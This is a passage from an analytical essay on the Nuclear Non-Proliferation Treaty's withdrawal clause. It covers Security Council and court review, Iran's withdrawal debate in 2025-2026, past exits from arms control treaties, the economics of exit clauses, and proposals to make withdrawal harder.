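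The Council could instead order the departing state to keep admitting inspectors and to make no nuclear weapons. The state would then owe those duties under the Charter, which prevails over other treaties, even after its NPT obligations ended. In practice, this could be close to keeping the state in the treaty. Bunn and Rhinelander go a little further and argue that by accepting Article X, the parties consented to the Council's control over withdrawals. A requirement to notify the Council is weak evidence of such consent, and the Council doesn't need that consent to use Chapter VII.

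In 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, the Security Council demanded in Resolution 1874 that the country retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the NPT. Evans reads the demand to return as an implicit admission that North Korea had left. The demand to retract the announcement suggests that it had not, since retracting a notice makes little sense once it has taken full effect. Evans also asks whether the Council exceeded its powers by telling a sovereign state to rejoin a treaty it had left under the treaty's own terms. He finds the argument for the Council more persuasive, because North Korea had openly admitted to a nuclear weapons programme.

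The Security Council veto favours the state that wants to leave. If the Council does nothing, the withdrawal takes effect when the notice period ends, so a departing state needs only one permanent member willing to veto action against it. A permanent member that was leaving could veto any binding measure against itself.

### Could a court hear a challenge?

The NPT has no article sending disputes to a court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction in some way. Of the five nuclear-weapon states, only Britain still accepts that jurisdiction in general, and it excludes most disputes about nuclear weapons. Iran accepted it in 2023, but only for disputes about state immunity. When the Marshall Islands sued Britain for failing to pursue disarmament under the NPT, the Court dismissed the case in 2016 because it found that no dispute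 between the two had existed when the case began.

If a court did have jurisdiction, the words "if it decides" probably wouldn't prevent all review. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the International Court of Justice interpreted a treaty that let a state refuse legal assistance if it considered that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. The Court accepted that this gave France very wide discretion but held that France had to use it in good faith. It found France's reasons acceptable, but also found that France had broken a separate duty to give Djibouti those reasons. Its only remedy was to declare the breach.

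That judgment supports a moderate version of the first reading. A court could ask whether a state had acted honestly and within the general scope of the clause, but it would not replace the state's view of its security with the court's own. The remedy also fits Asada's argument that failing to explain a decision is a breach but does not invalidate the decision.

The UN General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, and no permanent member could veto the request. The opinion would not bind anyone, and the Court would be unlikely to finish it within three months. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement provides for arbitration between the agency and the state. Since the agreement lasts only as long as the state is a party to the NPT, an arbitral tribunal might first have to decide whether a withdrawal was valid, which no tribunal has done.

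### Iran from June 2025 to December 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day and continued until 24 June, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025). The United States also struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. On 22 June Abbas Golroo, the head of the Iranian parliament's foreign relations committee, cited Article X as grounds for leaving the NPT, according to Iran International's *Iran has legal right to exit NPT after US strikes, MP says* (2025).

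Iran stayed in the treaty but restricted inspections. On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian put into force a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is technically close to the 90% used in weapons.

Two months later Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the Security Council had lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal. They accused Iran of violating the deal, from which the United States had withdrawn in 2018. The sanctions returned on 28 September, 30 days after the three governments' request. The Council had designed this procedure so that sanctions would return unless it voted to keep them lifted, which meant Russia and China could not veto their return. Both have joined Iran in rejecting the result as invalid.

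In January 2020, Iran threatened to leave the NPT if the nuclear deal's remaining parties took the dispute to the UN Security Council. When they did, President Pezeshkian said that Iran would not leave in response, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Members of parliament had a draft withdrawal law ready within days. In November 2025, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran's current decision was to remain a committed member (Tabnak's *Iran's current decision is to remain a committed NPT member* (2025)).

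Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, beginning a longer war. According to Dawn's *What the attack on Iran’s nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime* (2026), they hit Natanz on 2 March, and the IAEA later confirmed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant there. On 28 March Malek Shariati, a member of parliament, introduced a bill to leave the NPT. Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, notes that parliament had not met in person since the war began. Iran nevertheless submitted five working papers to the NPT's Review Conference that spring.

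The campaign for withdrawal resumed in the autumn. On 20 September another member of parliament, Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani, submitted an urgent proposal to its presiding board. He argued that after two rounds of attacks, belonging to the treaty brought Iran only harm. Nine days later the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said parliament would consider a withdrawal proposal (Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026)). By mid-November another senior member was calling withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to the Iranian state broadcaster (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)).

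On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said the bills were ready and members had the will to pass them urgently, but that the country's top leadership had to decide first. NEWSru.co.il, an Israeli news site, also quoted the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, as saying that the treaty applied to Iran as long as Iran remained in it. No vote or notice of withdrawal had been reported by early December.

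The three-month period would begin only when Iran notified the other parties and the Security Council, so a parliamentary vote would not start it. The Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, can veto a bill, and the Supreme Leader has the final say on strategic matters (Ghana News Agency's *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2025)).

### Do attacks on inspected sites qualify?

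Iran has a better case than either government that has used the wording before. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, called Iran's case "fairly straightforward" after the first strikes. On the first reading, Iran need only believe in good faith that the attacks jeopardized its supreme interests, which is easy to accept after two bombing campaigns.

Iran's case would probably succeed on the second reading too. Attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards are rare enough to be extraordinary. They relate to the treaty's subject matter, because Article III requires the safeguards and Article IV confirms the right to peaceful nuclear energy. One of the attackers, the United States, is a party to the NPT and one of its depositaries. The attacks have already taken place, so Iran would not have to rely on an expected danger, as the United States largely did in 2001.

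Israel and the United States told the Security Council in June 2025 that their attacks on Iran were self-defence. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), a legal commentary, doubts the claim that an Iranian attack was imminent. Iran would not have to prove the attacks unlawful to use Article X, because the clause concerns how events affect the withdrawing state, and even a lawful attack could jeopardize its supreme interests.

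Some of Iran's other complaints are much weaker. In September 2025 Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for parliament's national security committee, cited the return of UN sanctions alongside the strikes. In August 2026 he called withdrawal the "best response" to American economic pressure. Sanctions over a nuclear programme have some connection with the treaty, but economic pressure alone does not. On the second reading, a careful government would list the bombing in its statement of events and omit the economic complaints.

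The clause sets no time limit for giving notice. Harriman proposed one in 1963, but negotiators dropped it. Delay might still weaken Iran's case a little, because a notice given now would come almost eighteen months after the first strikes, and Iran has said several times since then that it would stay in the treaty. A critic could ask why Iran could no longer tolerate events it had lived with for so long. Iran could respond by pointing to the 2026 war as a new event.

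Both readings already favoured Iran when the facts supporting its case were weaker. In 2012 Joyner thought that Iran's complaints about sanctions, cyberattacks and the killing of its scientists were at least as compelling as the American reasons for leaving the ABM Treaty. That comparison sets a low standard, and it shows how an unchallenged withdrawal from one treaty can become an argument for leaving another.

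### Do Iran's own breaches bar the claim?

Article X does not bar a state in breach from leaving, so anyone who wants to stop Iran from withdrawing must rely on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. The same principle was used against North Korea, and it fit that case fairly well because North Korea's own conduct had prompted the inspection demand it complained about.

The principle works less well here. Even if Iran broke its safeguards agreement, the normal response is for the IAEA's Board to report the matter to the Security Council. JURIST's *The Non-Proliferation Regime in Peril* (2025) points out that the NPT does not authorise an attack on a party that fails to comply. Iran's breaches may help explain why Israel and the United States attacked, but the treaty does not provide for bombing as a consequence. The principle applies better to the sanctions, because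 the three European governments used an agreed procedure to respond to alleged violations.

The kind of breach also matters. Evans distinguishes the safeguards agreement, which he thinks Iran has probably violated, from Article II's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. He interprets the ban on "manufacture" narrowly, so that a state breaks it only by physically building a weapon or, at most, its key components. During the NPT negotiations, the Soviet Union proposed a further ban on preparing to manufacture weapons, and the United States rejected it. Evans concluded that Iran had not violated Article II, but he published this in February 2021, before Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. Changing his conclusion would take evidence of weapons work, not just of missing uranium.

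If Iran withdrew from the NPT, it would remain responsible for any breaches it committed while it was a party. The restored Security Council resolutions, which include a demand that Iran suspend enrichment, would also still apply because they rest on the UN Charter. This is one of the few cases in which the Council would not need a new vote to keep restrictions in place.

Good faith may be a greater difficulty for Iran than its past breaches. Baghaei says that the country has never sought nuclear weapons, and an Iranian report summarised by China Daily says the aim of leaving is to end "espionage" by inspectors. But in September 2026 Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, said that Iran should leave once it had a nuclear weapon. Veto, the Egyptian newspaper that reported the remark, also reported him saying that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal.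 His opinion does not prove what the government intends, but if the government followed his advice, it would break Article II before it left, and its statement of events would look like a pretext.

### What Iran gains by threatening to leave

The threat to withdraw gives Iran some bargaining power and does it little immediate harm. Rahman Ghahremanpour, an analyst in Tehran, said it was mainly meant to win concessions from Washington and the European governments, according to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026). The threat also lets Iranian politicians answer the complaint that membership did not protect the country from attack. *Iran Revives Threat to Withdraw From Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026), from the American policy institute FDD, reports that in March Baghaei asked what benefit there was in a treaty whose "bullying parties" denied Iran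 its rights and bombed its facilities.

Iran already avoids much of the inspection that withdrawal would end. In mid-November 2026 its foreign ministry said the IAEA would not get into the nuclear sites while the war continued, and the agency's head said he did not know where the uranium was or what condition it was in. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst quoted by DW, argues that Iran benefits from this uncertainty and that leaving the treaty would turn a dispute about compliance into "an explicit declaration of intent".

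Iranian officials say they have only suspended their safeguards agreement, much as North Korea claimed a special status between 1993 and 2003. But Iran must apply safeguards for as long as it is a party to the treaty, and Baghaei himself says the treaty still applies. Strictly speaking, Iran would be in a better legal position if it withdrew properly than it is in now, remaining a party and refusing inspections.

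The notice period helps explain why Iran hasn't left the treaty. The American drafters wanted three months for others to talk a state out of leaving, but Iran's enemies could use that time to attack it again. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that other governments would almost certainly take a notice as a sign that Iran wanted at least the option of a bomb, which could raise the risk of military action. He added that leaving could complicate Russia's work at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

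Ardestani warned that merely debating withdrawal in parliament could make things worse for Iran. Threats to withdraw may also become less convincing with repetition, since Iran has now stayed in the treaty through the return of sanctions and two rounds of bombing, either of which it could have cited as a reason to leave.

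## How often has the clause been used, and does it weaken a treaty?

Three states have completed four withdrawals under the supreme-interests clause since negotiators wrote it in 1963. North Korea left the NPT, the United States left the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty, and Russia left the CFE Treaty. No state gave notice under the clause in its first thirty years.

| Treaty | State | Notice | Took effect | Main events cited |
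|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | North Korea | March 1993, resumed January 2003 | January or April 2003 (disputed) | Military exercise, inspection demand, later American threats |
| ABM Treaty | United States | December 2001 | June 2002 | Spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction |
| INF Treaty | United States | February 2019 | August 2019 | Russia's alleged breach |
| CFE Treaty | Russia | June 2023 | November 2023 | NATO's enlargement |

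The count covers eleven arms control treaties with the clause, from the 1963 test ban to the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. It includes a withdrawal only if the departing state gave notice and treated the exit as complete. North Korea's two announcements count as one withdrawal because it presented the second as completing the first. The count excludes threats, suspensions, and a few lesser agreements with similar wording, such as the 1972 US–Soviet interim agreement on offensive missiles.

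Ten of the eleven treaties have entered into force. Four of those were between Washington and Moscow, and two of the four ended when a party withdrew under the clause. The other six are multilateral and have about 800 memberships in total. Two of those memberships have ended through withdrawal under the clause.

For comparison, *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) uses records from the UN and other organisations to count 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. By that standard, states very rarely leave multilateral arms control treaties. But many of the exits Helfer counted were routine, such as leaving an old labour convention when joining its replacement, and his count excludes bilateral treaties.

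Helfer also found that states leave old treaties more often than new ones. The treaties in the table fit that pattern, since each was about 25 years old or more when a state first gave notice.

### The INF Treaty: another party's breach as the event

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile within that range, and later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied this, and in January 2019 it gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. Russia also accused the United States of violations, for example by claiming that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's commission for such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 but resolved none of these accusations.

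In December 2018 Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It justified the suspension under the general law of material breach, but withdrew under the treaty's own clause, citing Russia's non-compliance as the extraordinary event. Because it used the clause, it did not have to prove the breach to anyone before leaving.

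This fit the clause better than the American note of 2001 did. The missile was directly related to the treaty that prohibited it, and when the NPT was drafted, American officials had mentioned violations more often than any other qualifying event. The claim about supreme interests is more debatable. The missile mainly threatened Europe and Asia, and the United States had tolerated the alleged violation for almost five years. Its NATO allies, who were within range, supported the decision.

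China was another motive for the United States to leave. It had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles that the treaty would have banned. President Trump mentioned China when he announced in October 2018 that he intended to withdraw. China's missiles might also have qualified as an extraordinary event, but they had accumulated over decades, and Russia's breach was much easier to defend as a reason.

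The United States said it would stay in the INF Treaty if Russia destroyed the missiles before the six-month notice period ended. Helfer notes that a notice period lets a state use the threat of leaving to bargain for changes. North Korea succeeded with this in 1993 under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Russia responded to the American notice by suspending the INF Treaty, and it kept its missiles. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first, then dropped that promise in August 2025.

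### The CFE Treaty: sixteen years from suspension to withdrawal

Russia complained that the CFE Treaty still divided Europe into the two alliances of 1990. By 2007 most of Moscow's former allies had joined NATO, as had the Baltic states, which were not parties to the treaty. The parties had signed an updated version in 1999 with limits for each country, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova.

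In June 2007 Russia called an emergency conference of the parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe over a deadlock that its own troops abroad had helped cause. It did not get what it wanted. The next month President Putin ordered the suspension of Russia's participation in the treaty, citing exceptional circumstances that affected Russia's security. The language resembled the withdrawal clause, but Russia did not withdraw. From 12 December it stopped accepting inspections and supplying data on its forces.

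The other parties kept trying to apply the treaty to Russia until November 2011, when the United States and its allies stopped sending Russia their own data. Russia left the treaty's consultative group in March 2015 and gave notice of withdrawal in June 2023, after Finland had joined NATO. By then it had been free of the treaty's limits in practice for over fifteen years and was fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine. The withdrawal brought Russia's legal position into line with its conduct and had almost no practical effect.

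The clause therefore had little to do with the treaty's collapse. Russia disabled the treaty in 2007 through a disputed suspension, although it could have lawfully withdrawn. Suspension kept a return possible and put pressure on NATO to ratify the 1999 version. Russia similarly suspended New START in 2023, and that treaty expired in February 2026 without either party having withdrawn.

### Treaties that nobody has left

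No party has withdrawn from the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention or the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. No party withdrew from START I before it expired in 2009. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has never entered into force, so its clause has not been tested.

A treaty can fail to restrain its members even if none of them withdraws. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it, which Finke notes Boris Yeltsin later admitted. Because the convention has no inspectors, the Soviet government could keep its weapons while remaining a member, and withdrawing would only have drawn attention to them. More generally, Helfer argues that a state has little reason to leave a treaty it can violate without being caught. North Korea, by contrast, gave notice of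 withdrawal in 1993, a month after the IAEA demanded a special inspection.

### Why an exit makes states readier to sign

A government that signs a treaty of unlimited duration can't know how its neighbours, technology or voters will change over the next thirty years. Helfer describes an exit clause as an easy way to reduce this risk, because the state can leave lawfully if the agreement turns out badly. More states should therefore join, and they may accept stricter obligations than they otherwise would. The NPT's history supports this, since the United States and the Soviet Union conceded the clause partly to reassure West Germany and Italy.

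Statistical work mostly describes how exit clauses are written. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) studied a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN Treaty Series, where states register their treaties. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports that 60% of them had an exit clause. These are presumably the 86 agreements whose notice periods Finke uses. Almost all the human rights agreements had a clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The most common notice periods were twelve and six months.

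Most of the agreements in this random sample were bilateral, and a minor agreement between two neighbours counts as much as the NPT. The sample's security agreements are therefore a poor guide to the large arms control treaties, nearly all of which have an exit clause. The study also can't show that an exit clause led any particular state to join. Peacock et al. (2020) write in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* that earlier studies had theorised that exit clauses attract members, especially when the notice period is long.

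*Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez 2016) notes that more than half of the agreements in Koremenos's later sample depart from the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months' notice. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) reports her finding that notice periods tend to be longer where each party would gain by cheating. Arms control clearly has that problem, yet most of these treaties require six months' notice or less. Perhaps the negotiators expected the supreme-interests condition to partly substitute for a longer notice period.

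### Why an easy exit makes the promise worth less

The clause reassures cautious governments but gives their treaty partners reason to worry. Helfer identifies two drawbacks: states may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and a state that expects its partners to leave has less reason to invest in the treaty. Under an arms treaty, such a state might keep a weapons programme in reserve or be slow to destroy old stocks.

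The danger is greater when one side performs first. Helfer calls this temporal opportunism and gives the example of Iran, which could build up a nuclear industry under the NPT and then withdraw. Many investment treaties guard against a similar risk, that a government could attract foreign factories, leave the treaty and then seize them. Those treaties often forbid withdrawal for the first ten years and protect existing investments for years after a state leaves, but the NPT has no equivalent provisions.

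Making exit very hard also has drawbacks, because states may refuse to sign, or they may stay and cheat when compliance becomes too burdensome. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, had no supreme-interests clause. It bound its parties until the end of 1936 and required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and had to wait out the term. Finke reports that several parties had by then broken the treaty, either outright or in spirit.

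### How much should an escape cost?

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, worked out how much a country must give up when it uses an escape clause for the clause to help. Their mathematical model treats trade between two identical countries that have agreed to keep barriers low as a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. In each period, each government faces unpredictable pressure from its own firms to raise barriers.

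Let *B* be what a government would gain in that period by breaking the agreement, and *k* the penalty for using the escape clause. *K* is the penalty at which a government would be indifferent between paying it and returning to the agreement, and abandoning the agreement for good. There are three possible outcomes:

- If *B* < *k*, the government complies, because escaping would cost more than it would gain.
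- If *B* ≥ *k* and *k* ≤ *K*, it pays the penalty, raises its barriers for a while and then returns.
- If both *B* and *k* are greater than *K*, it abandons the agreement and cooperation ends.

The clause is useful only if the penalty for using it, *k*, is higher than the everyday temptation, *B*, but no higher than *K*. In an invented example, *B* is normally 2 but rises to 8 in a crisis, and *K* is 6. With a penalty of 1, governments would use the clause all the time. With a penalty of 4, they would comply in normal years and use the clause only in a crisis. With a penalty of 7, a crisis would end the agreement, as it would if there were no clause.

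Without an escape clause, cooperation lasts only if the largest possible temptation is smaller than the value of future cooperation, or max *B* < [δ/(1 − δ)] × (*P* − *N*). Here δ is the weight a government gives to the next period, and *P* and *N* are its average payoffs with and without cooperation. A short-sighted government has a low δ and easily fails this test. An escape clause can keep even that government in the agreement if the penalty is low enough.

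Rosendorff and Milner illustrate the model with trade rules but do not test it statistically. Between 1950 and 1994, governments used the main escape clause of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, 150 times. A government that used it had to compensate the exporting countries or face retaliation. Governments used anti-dumping duties, which carried no such penalty, over two thousand times from 1970. The model predicts this pattern, although the two measures also differ in other ways.

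### What does the supreme-interests clause cost its user?

The supreme-interests clause is not strictly an escape clause in this sense, because a state that uses it leaves the treaty permanently. Rosendorff and Milner observe that the ABM and INF treaties had no provision for temporary escape. They suggest that arms control needs such a provision less than trade does, since sudden domestic pressure is rarer there. Russia's suspensions of the CFE Treaty and New START weaken that suggestion, because both times Russia wanted a way out short of permanent withdrawal and took one that the treaty did not provide.

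The reasoning about penalties still applies. The penalty for leaving should outweigh what a state would gain by leaving in ordinary times, but be smaller than the penalty for cheating secretly, so that a state in real difficulty gives notice and the others have time to respond.

The clause requires little of a withdrawing state beyond observing the notice period and, in most of these treaties, stating the extraordinary events behind its decision. It does not require compensation. A government with a weak case may be embarrassed to claim that its supreme interests are in danger, but having to make that claim did not stop any of the four withdrawals.

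Most of what a state loses by withdrawing comes from what other states do afterwards. When the United States left the INF Treaty, for example, Russia no longer had to deny having a banned missile. Leaving a multilateral treaty does not release the other parties from their obligations, so the loss depends on what the treaty provides. Helfer contrasts trade agreements, whose benefits a state loses when it leaves, with treaties that provide a public good, whose benefits nobody can withhold from a state outside them. The NPT is largely of the second kind. South Korea and Japan still may not build nuclear weapons, so North Korea kept the benefit of their promise after it withdrew. After Russia left the CFE Treaty, most of the other parties denied it a similar advantage by suspending the treaty.

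Withdrawal can also damage a state's reputation, though less than breach does. Helfer argues that a state which rarely leaves treaties, and can point to changed circumstances, loses about as much standing as if it had never joined. A state that leaves repeatedly, or after taking the benefits, looks more like one that breaks its word. On this view, North Korea's reputation should have suffered badly, but the country was already isolated and suspected of cheating, so it had little reputation left to lose.

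Withdrawal may also lead to sanctions, lost trade or military attack, depending heavily on which state is leaving. Rosendorff and Milner's model omits this difference, because its two countries are identical and face the same penalty. The United States drew mild complaints when it left the ABM Treaty, while Iran has to consider whether a notice would bring more bombing. The states whose departure does the most damage face the smallest penalties for using the clause. Three of the four withdrawals were by the United States and Russia, which are permanent members of the Security Council and have the largest nuclear arsenals.

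### Would the same states have left anyway?

Four withdrawals in sixty years is weak evidence that the clause does little harm, because the states most likely to use it may never have joined. France and China, the two countries that worried the negotiators in 1963, stayed out of the test ban and went on testing in the atmosphere. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the NPT. Helfer suggests that governments often join only the treaties they already intend to keep. If so, withdrawals would be rare however easy the clause made them.

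Comparing treaties with and without exit clauses raises a similar problem. Negotiators may insist on exit clauses in treaties where they expect trouble. Those treaties would then lose more members even if the clause itself had no effect. The opposite bias is also possible, if governments offer easy exits only where they think nobody will want to leave.

Arms control partly avoids this problem because later drafters copied the 1963 sentence almost as a matter of routine. But nearly every major arms control treaty now has the clause, so there are almost none without it for comparison.

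Each state that used the clause could probably have stopped complying without it. The United States could have relied on material breach in 2019 and, less convincingly, on changed circumstances in 2001. Russia had already stopped applying the CFE Treaty, and North Korea was breaking its safeguards agreement before it left the NPT. The clause made these exits easier to defend, which probably mattered most for the American exit in 2001, because the alternative legal argument was weak.

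No other party has withdrawn from the NPT in the 23 years since North Korea left, not even South Korea or Japan, which had the most reason to reconsider. Both have American security guarantees, which may have done more than the treaty to keep them in it.

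## What has been tried to make withdrawal harder?

After North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, governments and expert groups proposed ways to slow the next withdrawal, penalize it or make it less useful to the state that left. Few were put into practice. The Security Council endorsed some of the ideas in 2009, mostly as recommendations, and the NPT's text has not changed. Some other treaties go further and prevent a party from leaving during a war.

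Article VIII of the NPT makes it nearly impossible to amend the treaty to restrict withdrawal. A majority of all the parties must approve an amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board. The amendment then binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that wanted to keep its current right to withdraw could decline to ratify. Most reformers therefore turned to the Security Council, the review conferences, or the contracts under which states buy nuclear equipment.

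### Making the Security Council respond

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested that any notice of withdrawal "should prompt an automatic review" by the UN Security Council. A panel of former ministers and presidents, appointed by the UN secretary-general, wanted a notice to trigger immediate verification of the state's compliance with the treaty. Bunn and Rhinelander, who report both ideas, wanted the Council to announce in advance that it would examine whether any withdrawal was meant to let the state make nuclear weapons.

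An automatic review would make it harder for the Council to put off an awkward case, as it did in 2003, but it would not have changed what China was willing to accept that year. Immediate verification would do more, because inspectors could look for violations while the state was still obliged to let them in. But if the state refused, the Council would need a binding resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

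Another idea was for parties to voluntarily renounce their right to withdraw, at least until the next review conference. Governments that were unlikely to leave anyway would probably have been the most willing to do this.

### Should a violator be allowed to leave?

In April 2004, at a meeting to prepare for the 2005 Review Conference, Germany proposed the toughest rule. It wanted the parties to agree that a state could not withdraw if it "is or is alleged to be" in breach of the NPT, according to *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 2005). Others suggested that a state should have to prove its full compliance through inspections before withdrawing.

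The word "alleged" is a serious weakness, since a rival's accusation might be enough to stop a state from withdrawing. Article X contains no exception for violators, so the parties would have been adding one and calling it an interpretation. Under either rule, Iran could not leave today, although the attacks on its nuclear sites give it a good case for withdrawing under the clause. Even the United States, which wanted penalties for violators that withdrew, accepted that they could leave.

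The preparatory meetings ended in disagreement over other issues and endorsed none of these proposals. The 2005 conference then ended without any substantive agreement.

### What Article 70 preserves

Germany also asked the parties to confirm that a state remains accountable for breaches it committed before leaving. This was much less controversial, because Article 70 of the Vienna Convention already establishes this. Withdrawal ends a state's future duties, but not any "right, obligation or legal situation" already created by carrying out the treaty.

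Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that withdraws from a treaty remains responsible for breaches it committed while it was a party. Suppose a state secretly builds a plutonium plant, withdraws from the NPT two years later and then makes a bomb. Other parties can still demand reparation because it hid the plant from inspectors. But making the bomb, which they fear most, does not breach the NPT, because the state's duties under the treaty had already ended.

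Some governments read Article 70 more broadly. *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper for the 2026 Review Conference by the Vienna Group of Ten, which includes Australia, Canada and Sweden, sets out principles for withdrawal. It states that withdrawal should not affect earlier legal situations, "including those related to IAEA safeguards". That is hard to reconcile with the standard safeguards agreement, which lasts only as long as the state is a party to the NPT. Under Article 70, a state that has withdrawn no longer has to perform future duties, such as admitting inspectors the following year. The group's argument is stronger for duties that were already due before withdrawal, such as answering the IAEA's questions about missing uranium.

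The paper also says that a state can use its right to withdraw only "in the face of extraordinary events" that have jeopardized its supreme interests. It leaves out the treaty's words "if it decides", and this omission favours the view that the condition is a real limit.

### Safeguards that continue, and equipment that goes back

Several governments wanted to stop a departing state from making weapons with what it had acquired by promising peaceful use.

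Germany proposed that all nuclear equipment, technology and know-how obtained through membership should stay under IAEA safeguards and in peaceful use forever. Luxembourg, which held the EU presidency during the 2005 conference, recommended similar terms for all of a state's existing nuclear facilities and materials. France went further and wanted to bar a departing state from using what it had acquired from others as a party, and to have those items returned to the suppliers.

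In 2008 the United States and South Korea jointly called on all states to stop nuclear cooperation with any country that withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Christopher Ford, the senior American official for non-proliferation until January 2021, reports in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that they also wanted the withdrawing country to eliminate or return its imported nuclear items, and the Security Council to keep safeguards in place there.

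Continuing safeguards after a state leaves the NPT is technically simple. The IAEA has an older type of safeguards agreement that covers particular materials and facilities and does not depend on NPT membership. A state could agree in advance that an agreement of this type would replace the standard one if it withdrew.

Getting nuclear supplies back is harder, because a supplier can't dismantle a working reactor without the host's cooperation and nobody can return training. Bunn and Rhinelander found it unclear what North Korea would have had to give up under the French proposal, since it had built its own reactor and probably fuelled it largely from its own mines. Iran's enrichment programme began with black-market centrifuge designs, which no supply contract covers. A return clause would do more to restrain a country that depended on imported power reactors and wanted to keep them running.

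Return clauses have one legal advantage, which is that nobody has to reinterpret Article X to use them, because a supplier may set its own conditions of sale and a buyer can refuse them. Since 1978, US law has generally required the country's nuclear cooperation agreements to let the United States demand the return of what it supplied if the buyer tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement.

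### What Resolution 1887 added

The Security Council took up several of these ideas in Resolution 1887, adopted unanimously in September 2009 at a summit chaired by President Obama. The resolution encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to demand the return of nuclear material and equipment, and urged them to make lasting safeguards a condition of supply.

Ford calls the resolution non-binding and the only action taken on any of the governments' proposals. He is right that it imposed no duties on a withdrawing state, but he leaves out two passages. In one, the Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", including the events the state cited. In the other, it affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations committed before it left. The Council thus adopted a mild form of ElBaradei's automatic review and confirmed the rule in Article 70. No state has given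 notice under the NPT since then, so nobody knows how quickly the Council would act.

The 2010 Review Conference, held the following May, was a better opportunity than most because the parties agreed on a final document. However, their 64-point action plan contained no action on withdrawal. The conference president's review of the treaty noted that many states accepted that a withdrawing state remains responsible for past breaches, and that suppliers could consider return clauses, but it did not commit anyone to these views.

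### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left the treaty. In January 2020 he published a plan for a binding Security Council resolution that would apply to every state and be in place before any of them gave notice of withdrawal. He accepted that nobody could deny states the right to withdraw, but aimed to make using it less attractive.

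As Ford describes the proposal, the IAEA would gain wider inspection rights in any state it found to have violated its safeguards agreement. A withdrawing state would have to keep its most sensitive plants, those that can make weapons material, under "irreversible" safeguards, and could not use any previously safeguarded materials or facilities for weapons. The UN Security Council would also declare in advance that any notice of withdrawal was a threat to international peace and security, the finding on which sanctions depend. As an alternative, Goldschmidt suggested limiting that declaration to states that the IAEA had already found in violation.

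The plan's main strength is that Council members would vote before they knew which country the rules would affect, so they might be more willing to accept them than if an ally's interests were at stake. Once adopted, the safeguards duties would bind a departing state without another vote. Sanctions would still need a vote, which a permanent member could veto to protect an ally.

Declaring every withdrawal a threat to peace would also include countries that posed no such threat. Ford supports deterring almost all withdrawals but makes an exception for a state whose survival is at stake, such as Poland or South Korea if American guarantees collapsed and Russia or China threatened to invade. He thinks the case for this exception is especially strong if the threatened state is a democracy and its enemy a dictatorship. He cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons,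 which he says found their use lawful when a state's survival was at stake, but the Court said it could not decide whether such use would be lawful or unlawful.

All the countries in Ford's example are American allies or partners, while his examples of withdrawals to deter include ones by Iran and Turkey. Turkey is also an American ally, but he has in mind a Turkey that withdraws to gain status rather than to survive. The distinction may be defensible, but it would be hard to write into a general rule, and governments that already consider the treaty unequal would be even harder to persuade.

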